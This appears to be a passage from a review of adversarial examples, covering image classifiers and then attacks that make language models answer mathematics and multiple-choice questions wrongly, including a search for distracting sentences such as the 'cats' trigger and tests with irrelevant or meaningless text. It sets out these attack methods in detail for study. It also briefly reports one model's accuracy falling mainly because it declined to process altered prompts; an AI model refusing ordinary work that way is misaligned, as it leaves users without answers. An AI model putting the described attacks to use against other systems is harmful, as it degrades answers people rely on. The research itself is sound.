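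Adversarial images that exploit bugs in the model rather than real features of the data, such as those made with Nakkiran's method, are also fragile. After the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training were applied, these images kept their target label only 4% of the time and usually went back to their original label, while ordinary PGD images kept theirs 95% of the time.

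These results matter for measurements of boundary distance. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 1/255 allows an l2 length of at most 0.22, and good untargeted attacks often need less than that to fool a standard network. Many of the nearest boundary points may therefore be specific to one trained network. PGD doesn't stop at the nearest boundary, so the near absence of bugs at 8/255 doesn't mean these boundaries have disappeared. Crawford and colleagues calculated these shares only for PGD. Scoring minimum-norm attacks the same way would show how many of the nearest boundary points are bugs.

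However, the score counts any perturbation that affects all the copies as one that exploits features of the data, even though it could instead exploit a flaw shared by networks with the same architecture. Interference from superposition, which Gorton and Lewis suspect is the main cause of adversarial examples, could be one such flaw.

### What people see in attacked images

If a perturbation contains real evidence for the wrong class, people might notice some of it too. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018 by showing people images for less than a tenth of a second and asking them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made each perturbation using several networks at once, so that it would transfer, and allowed changes of up to 32/255. As a control, they added the same perturbation upside down, which kept its size and contrast but made it much less effective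 against networks. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright than when it was inverted.

People saw the images only briefly, which limits what we can conclude from this result. The perturbations were also large enough to see, and some changed edges and textures in ways that might mislead anyone.

In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone asked whether people can guess a network's mistakes when they have time to look. Many of their images were abstract patterns that networks confidently label as objects, rather than slightly altered photographs. In the first experiment, people saw 48 such images, each with the network's label and a random alternative, and picked the label they thought a machine would choose. They agreed with the network 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and 98% of participants did better than chance. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle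 of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, discusses such guesses along with the relabelling experiment, and suggests that people may miss non-robust features because their vision is less acute or because they can't combine faint details spread across an image.

A choice between two labels can exaggerate this agreement. Someone who sees a pattern of curved red lines might choose "baseball" over "school bus" without thinking that it looks like a baseball. In 2020, Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and ran five new experiments. They found that agreement was much weaker and more variable than Zhou and Firestone had reported, and depended on the choice of images and alternatives. For images made with some well-known methods, people didn't agree with networks at all.

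Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues used a more sensitive test in 2023, with ordinary photographs and no time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" slightly but reliably more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. This is evidence that people can detect something in the perturbations, but it doesn't show that they mistake the object for a cat, since they had to choose a version even if neither looked like one.

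The strongest effects on people come from attacks on adversarially trained networks. In 2023, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo found that small perturbations made with standard networks left people's labels almost unchanged. Perturbations of the same size made with adversarially trained networks often changed what people reported seeing, and could steer them towards a chosen class. People's judgments are therefore sensitive to small changes in some directions around a photograph, but these are mostly not the directions in which standard networks are most easily fooled.

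### From a wrong label to a missing concept

Adversarial examples are often taken as proof that networks don't understand what they classify. The argument runs as follows:

1. A tiny change to a picture of a dog makes the network stop calling it a dog.
2. A system that used the concept of a dog would not change its answer.
3. Therefore, the network doesn't use the concept of a dog.

The first premise is true of standard networks for almost every image, but only because an attacker searches for the worst possible change. Random changes several times as large rarely change the label. The premise holds for fewer images when networks are adversarially trained. The best one on RobustBench still labels about 74% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack, so the argument doesn't apply to those images.

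The second premise has bigger problems because it assumes that a system either relies entirely on a concept or doesn't use it at all. Suppose a network adds up visible evidence for "dog", worth 2 points, and a faint pattern, worth 1 point, and answers "dog" if the total is positive. An attack can lower the score from the visible evidence by only 0.2 but can change the score from the pattern from 1 to −3. The total falls from 3 to −1.2, and the label changes even though most of the original score came from the visible evidence. The error shows that the network also used the faint pattern.

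Real networks seem to use both robust and non-robust features. In *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one both classified about 33,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images correctly. When the researchers removed the fine detail from these images, the standard network was still right on 85.1% of them, so it could usually classify them from coarse shapes and colours. Fine detail isn't exactly the same as non-robust features, but attacks on standard networks often exploit it.

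Human errors are a problem for the second premise too. If changing an answer after a small perturbation proved that a system lacked a concept, Gaziv and colleagues' results would imply that people lack concepts of everyday objects. A defender could weaken the premise to require only that a system resist changes that people easily ignore. Standard networks would still fail this test, but the argument would then show only that networks and people are sensitive to different things. That is a weaker conclusion than saying networks have no concept of a dog.

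Focusing on worst cases can mislead, but good performance on typical images doesn't prove understanding either. The clearest example is the relabelling experiment, in which a network trained on a set where every visible dog was labelled "frog" still correctly labelled 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Someone who saw only its correct answers might assume that it had learned what dogs look like.

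Ordinary changes to images are often a better test of what a network relies on. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. On one set of tissue images, the new network reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, although some of this could be due to the leakage that Goh described. The paper also compared standard and adversarially trained networks on images with changes such as blur, noise and altered contrast. The table shows accuracy averaged over classes for two of the sets.

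| Images | Standard, unaltered | Standard, changed | Adversarially trained, unaltered | Adversarially trained, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | 88.6% | 24.9% | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 27.7% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The standard networks were more accurate on unaltered images but much worse on changed ones. Nobody designed these changes to fool a particular network, so the drop is better evidence of fragile reasoning than an adversarial error would be. But the standard networks hadn't trained on such changes, and training on them might have narrowed the gap.

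Non-robust features may also cause mistakes on unaltered photographs. Zhang and colleagues found 2,140 ImageNet validation images, or 4.3%, that the standard network got wrong and the adversarially trained one got right. Removing fine detail corrected the standard network's answer on up to 31.8% of them. But when they transplanted the fine detail into other images, it produced the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time, so its effect depended on the rest of the picture.

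Zhang and colleagues conclude that brittle patterns actively misled the network on these images. But chance could explain part of the effect. Any two networks disagree on some images, and many of these are probably close to a boundary, where almost any change can correct the label. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group and added a similar number of new ones, as one would expect if many were borderline. Comparing two standard networks in the same way would show how much of the effect is due to non-robust features.

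## Attacks that cause any wrong answer in language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a logit for every token that could come next. Predicting one token is like image classification with a very long list of classes, and the decision boundary is again where the two highest logits tie. An attack can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't change text in small continuous steps because there is nothing between the words "cat" and "dog".

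### Measuring distance between texts

One way around this is to attack the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token inside the model. An attack can shift these vectors by any amount, so norms and gradients work as they do for images. Elimadi used such attacks to train the more robust copies of GPT-2. But hardly any of the shifted vectors correspond to a real token, so a short distance to the boundary in embedding space doesn't mean that anyone could type a text that crosses it.

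The other way is to count edits, such as added words or sentences. The boundary distance is then the smallest number of edits that changes the model's answer without changing the correct one. A small perturbation budget practically guarantees that an image of a dog still looks like a dog, but a one-character edit to text can change the right answer, as when "10 months" becomes "19 months". Someone therefore has to check that each altered text still means the same thing.

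This definition also requires a correct answer, which a mathematics problem has but a poem or a summary doesn't, so it's often unclear what would count as wrong. Scoring can be misleading even in mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the presentation of mathematics problems in 13 ways, for example by running the text vertically. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Claude's drop came mainly from declining to process the altered prompts rather than from solving problems incorrectly.

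Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. One wrong answer after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused it. Showing that the edit matters requires a higher error rate on the edited question than on the original, with each asked repeatedly.

### Classifying points from examples in the prompt

In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) studied in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. They used a task for which they could draw the whole decision boundary. Each prompt listed pairs of numbers labelled "Foo" or "Bar" and asked for the label of a new pair. They treated each pair as a point on a plane and asked for the label of every point on a 50 by 50 grid. For the open models,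 they compared the logits of the two labels.

In one test, the prompt contained 128 examples from two classes that a straight line could separate. Conventional classifiers produced smooth boundaries, but the language models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, produced irregular, fragmented regions. Larger models and more examples improved accuracy but did not make the boundaries smoother. The boundary also changed when the researchers shuffled the same 32 examples or renamed the labels.

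Fawzi and colleagues found that the decision regions of image classifiers seem to be connected, even if they look separate in a two-dimensional slice. Here the whole input space is two-dimensional, so a patch surrounded by the other label really is separate.

The boundaries may be irregular partly because the models read numbers as text. The points (23, 40) and (24, 40) are neighbours on the plane, but a model has to learn that the tokens "23" and "24" represent similar quantities. Consistent with this, training Llama 3 8B's embedding or attention layers on other classification tasks made its boundaries smoother, while training only its last layer helped less. Training on straight-line tasks alone also smoothed the boundaries on curved tasks and on tasks with three or four classes. Small transformers that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch on this kind of task also learned smooth boundaries,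 so the irregularity isn't inherent in the architecture.

These models date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer with only a label. A newer model that can reason before answering might first work out the dividing line between labels, which could produce a very different map.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that make a model more likely to get any mathematics problem wrong, much as a universal perturbation works on most images. Their main target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Because attacking R1 directly would have been slow and expensive, they searched for the sentences using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3:

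1. They collected 2,000 problems and removed the 382 that V3 got wrong, leaving 1,618.
2. GPT-4o added text before or after each problem and revised it up to 20 times, until V3 gave a wrong answer. This worked on 574 problems, or 35%.
3. They gave those 574 altered problems to R1, which got 114 wrong.
4. They checked R1's failures by hand. Only 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was wrong on about 80% of those.

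By these percentages, about 55 of the 114 failures were genuine. Some may have been ordinary mistakes, because the first step removed the problems that V3 got wrong, not those that R1 would have got wrong anyway.

From these cases, the researchers chose three additions that don't depend on the problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
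- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

They tested these on 225 problems, using R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The table shows the error rates. The paper reports each sentence's effect as a multiple of the normal error rate, so the middle three rows are calculated from those multiples, assuming the paper lists the sentences in the same order throughout.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
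|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Savings advice | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| Cat fact | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Suggested answer | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Wrong with at least one of the three | 4.5% | 8.0% |

The paper's main claim is that the sentences triple the error rate, which comes from comparing the first and last rows. This isn't a fair comparison, because the last row gives each model three chances to fail. If a model has an error rate e and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in three tries is

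1 − (1 − e)³

If the added sentences had no effect and errors were independent, R1 would give at least one wrong answer in three tries on 4.4% of problems, and the smaller model on 8.2%, almost exactly the reported results. The true figures are probably lower because errors tend to fall on the same hard problems. Still, the rows for single sentences are a better guide to the sentences' effect.

In those rows, the largest increase is 2.7 percentage points. R1's increase from 1.5% to 3.0% amounts to only three or four of the 225 problems. According to the abstract, the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in the table it has no effect on R1 and raises the smaller model's error rate by about a quarter.

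A later version of the study tested more models on 1,000 grade-school problems. *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?* from Weights & Biases reports that some models became up to 700% more likely to answer incorrectly, and that telling them to ignore unrelated statements helped but did not solve the problem. The 700% figure is hard to interpret without the normal error rates, because it could mean an increase from 0.5% to 4% or from 5% to 40%.

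### Meaningless text and repeated tries

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested newer models with text that wasn't designed to mislead them. Before each question, they inserted about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, such as random strings of three to eight letters. They asked each question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it, using ten different passages. Most models answered without extended reasoning, and those in which it couldn't be turned off used the lowest setting.

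For each question, they calculated the change in the share of correct answers. Averaging these changes lets gains and losses cancel out, so they also averaged the size of the changes, ignoring direction, and called this instability. A third measure is the average drop on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. From the last two measures, they subtracted the amount that chance variation between repeated answers would produce. The table shows results for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. All columns except the first are in percentage points.

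| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Drop on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The meaningless text barely changed the average accuracy of most models, but it made some questions much harder and others easier. Even ten tokens had a measurable effect on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Random noise rarely changes an image classifier's label, but this doesn't show that language models are more fragile, because there is no common scale for comparing 10,000 tokens with a change in pixel values.

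The affected questions also differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Adversarial images, by contrast, often transfer from one network to another. The changes tended to be larger on questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time without the added text. We would expect this if those questions were close to a boundary, but the correlation was only 0.21 when Zhang and colleagues measured the uncertainty and the change on separate sets of answers.

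Models can also be inconsistent without any irrelevant text, because even a low error rate adds up over repeated tries. If a model had an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly on each try, it would answer correctly five times in a row on only 86% of questions.

An attacker can exploit this effect by trying many harmless variants and keeping one that the model gets wrong. With a 2% chance of error per try, 20 tries would produce at least one error on 33% of questions, close to the 35% that Rajeev and colleagues achieved against V3. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't, so it doesn't show that the added text was useless. Asking V3 each unaltered problem 20 times would show how much the text contributed.

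### Misleading passages and longer reasoning

Passages that look relevant do more damage than random text. In an early example, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models grade-school mathematics problems with an added clause that had no bearing on the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, as *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) recounts.

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) ran a larger test, giving 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems with and without a passage that looked relevant but wasn't needed. Each model answered every version five times. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The table compares models that reason at length by default, models that can but don't by default, and models without a reasoning mode.

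| Models | Accuracy without passage | Accuracy with passage | Change in points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default (17) | 66.5% | 55.1% | −11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% | −12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% | −13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the differences in percentage points are too small to be statistically significant. However, the reasoning models lost a smaller share of the answers they had gotten right without the passage. The models compared also differ in more than whether they reason, so letting the same model reason for longer is a better test.

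Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that more reasoning generally made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. It often reduced the attacks' success rate to nearly zero, but there were important exceptions. Zhang and colleagues found that a little reasoning helped a lot. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the drop on its worst tenth of questions from 19.7 to 6.4. Switching GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to a low setting also helped greatly, but raising the setting from medium to high did not reduce the worst drops any further.

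The benefits may level off because extra reasoning corrects some kinds of mistakes better than others. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at the high setting, most of its calculation errors disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Extra steps can help a model catch an arithmetic slip. They help less if it has already treated an irrelevant passage as part of the problem, because every later step can then be correct and still lead to a wrong answer.

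Tests with misleading details fit this explanation. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models did better than standard ones on mathematics problems with distracting information, but their accuracy still fell by 14 to 20 points, even though they wrote about five times as many tokens. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and suggests training on attacked inputs first to make the extra reasoning more effective.

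### Tracing a wrong answer back to its cause

A changed answer shows that the added text had an effect only if the answer changes more often with the text than in repeated runs without it. Even then, the change doesn't show which step went wrong. Three examples from Rajeev and colleagues seem to involve quite different mistakes.

In the first, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has monthly expenses of $1,500 and earns back the cost in ten months. The correct monthly revenue is $2,500 + $1,500 = $4,000. With the savings advice added, V3 answered $4,625. This is exactly the revenue she would need if she saved 20% of her profit and used the rest to pay back the cost:

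2,500 / 0.8 + 1,500 = 4,625

V3 therefore probably treated the advice as a condition and solved the resulting problem correctly. The advice is about money, like the problem, so some people might read it the same way.

The second problem is to find the probability of at least ten heads in 12 coin flips if the first two are heads. There are 56 ways to get at least eight heads in the other ten flips, so the answer is 56/1,024, or 7/128. With the cat fact added, V3 answered 7/32, which is 56/256. It seems to have counted the outcomes correctly but divided by 2⁸ instead of 2¹⁰. This error is unrelated to the content of the cat fact, and V3 might occasionally make it without the extra sentence.

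In the third, R1 had to find the length of one side of a triangle, which is 61. When the problem suggested that the answer might be around 175, R1's written solution used a wrong equation, reached a contradiction and then gave 175, citing the suggestion. The suggestion explains the final number, but the solution had gone wrong before R1 mentioned it. The published example leaves out the much longer reasoning that came before this solution, so it isn't clear whether the suggestion also caused the first mistake.

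When Akimitsu asked for explanations and had them graded too, the misleading passage reduced the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1% and the share of correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%. The share of answers that followed from the written reasoning hardly changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. Most of the wrong answers therefore did not come after correct reasoning. But the same AI judge graded the answers and the reasoning, so a wrong answer may have made it more likely to mark the reasoning as wrong.

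An answer can also match the written reasoning without depending on it. A more direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into partly completed solutions and had models continue from there. Accuracy fell by 18% on average, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o mini carried a wrong number through the rest of its calculation without correcting it, so its answer depended on that step.

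The same method could trace the effect of an irrelevant sentence. Researchers would compare many solutions written with and without the sentence, find the earliest error that it makes more common, and correct only that step before letting the model continue. If the answer then becomes correct, the sentence probably caused the failure at that step. This wouldn't show what went wrong inside the model when it wrote the step. To investigate that, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* looks for the internal components responsible when an irrelevant clause leads to a wrong answer. A drop in accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that doesn't reason from one that reasons about the wrong problem, though Mirzadeh and colleagues had taken such failures as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.
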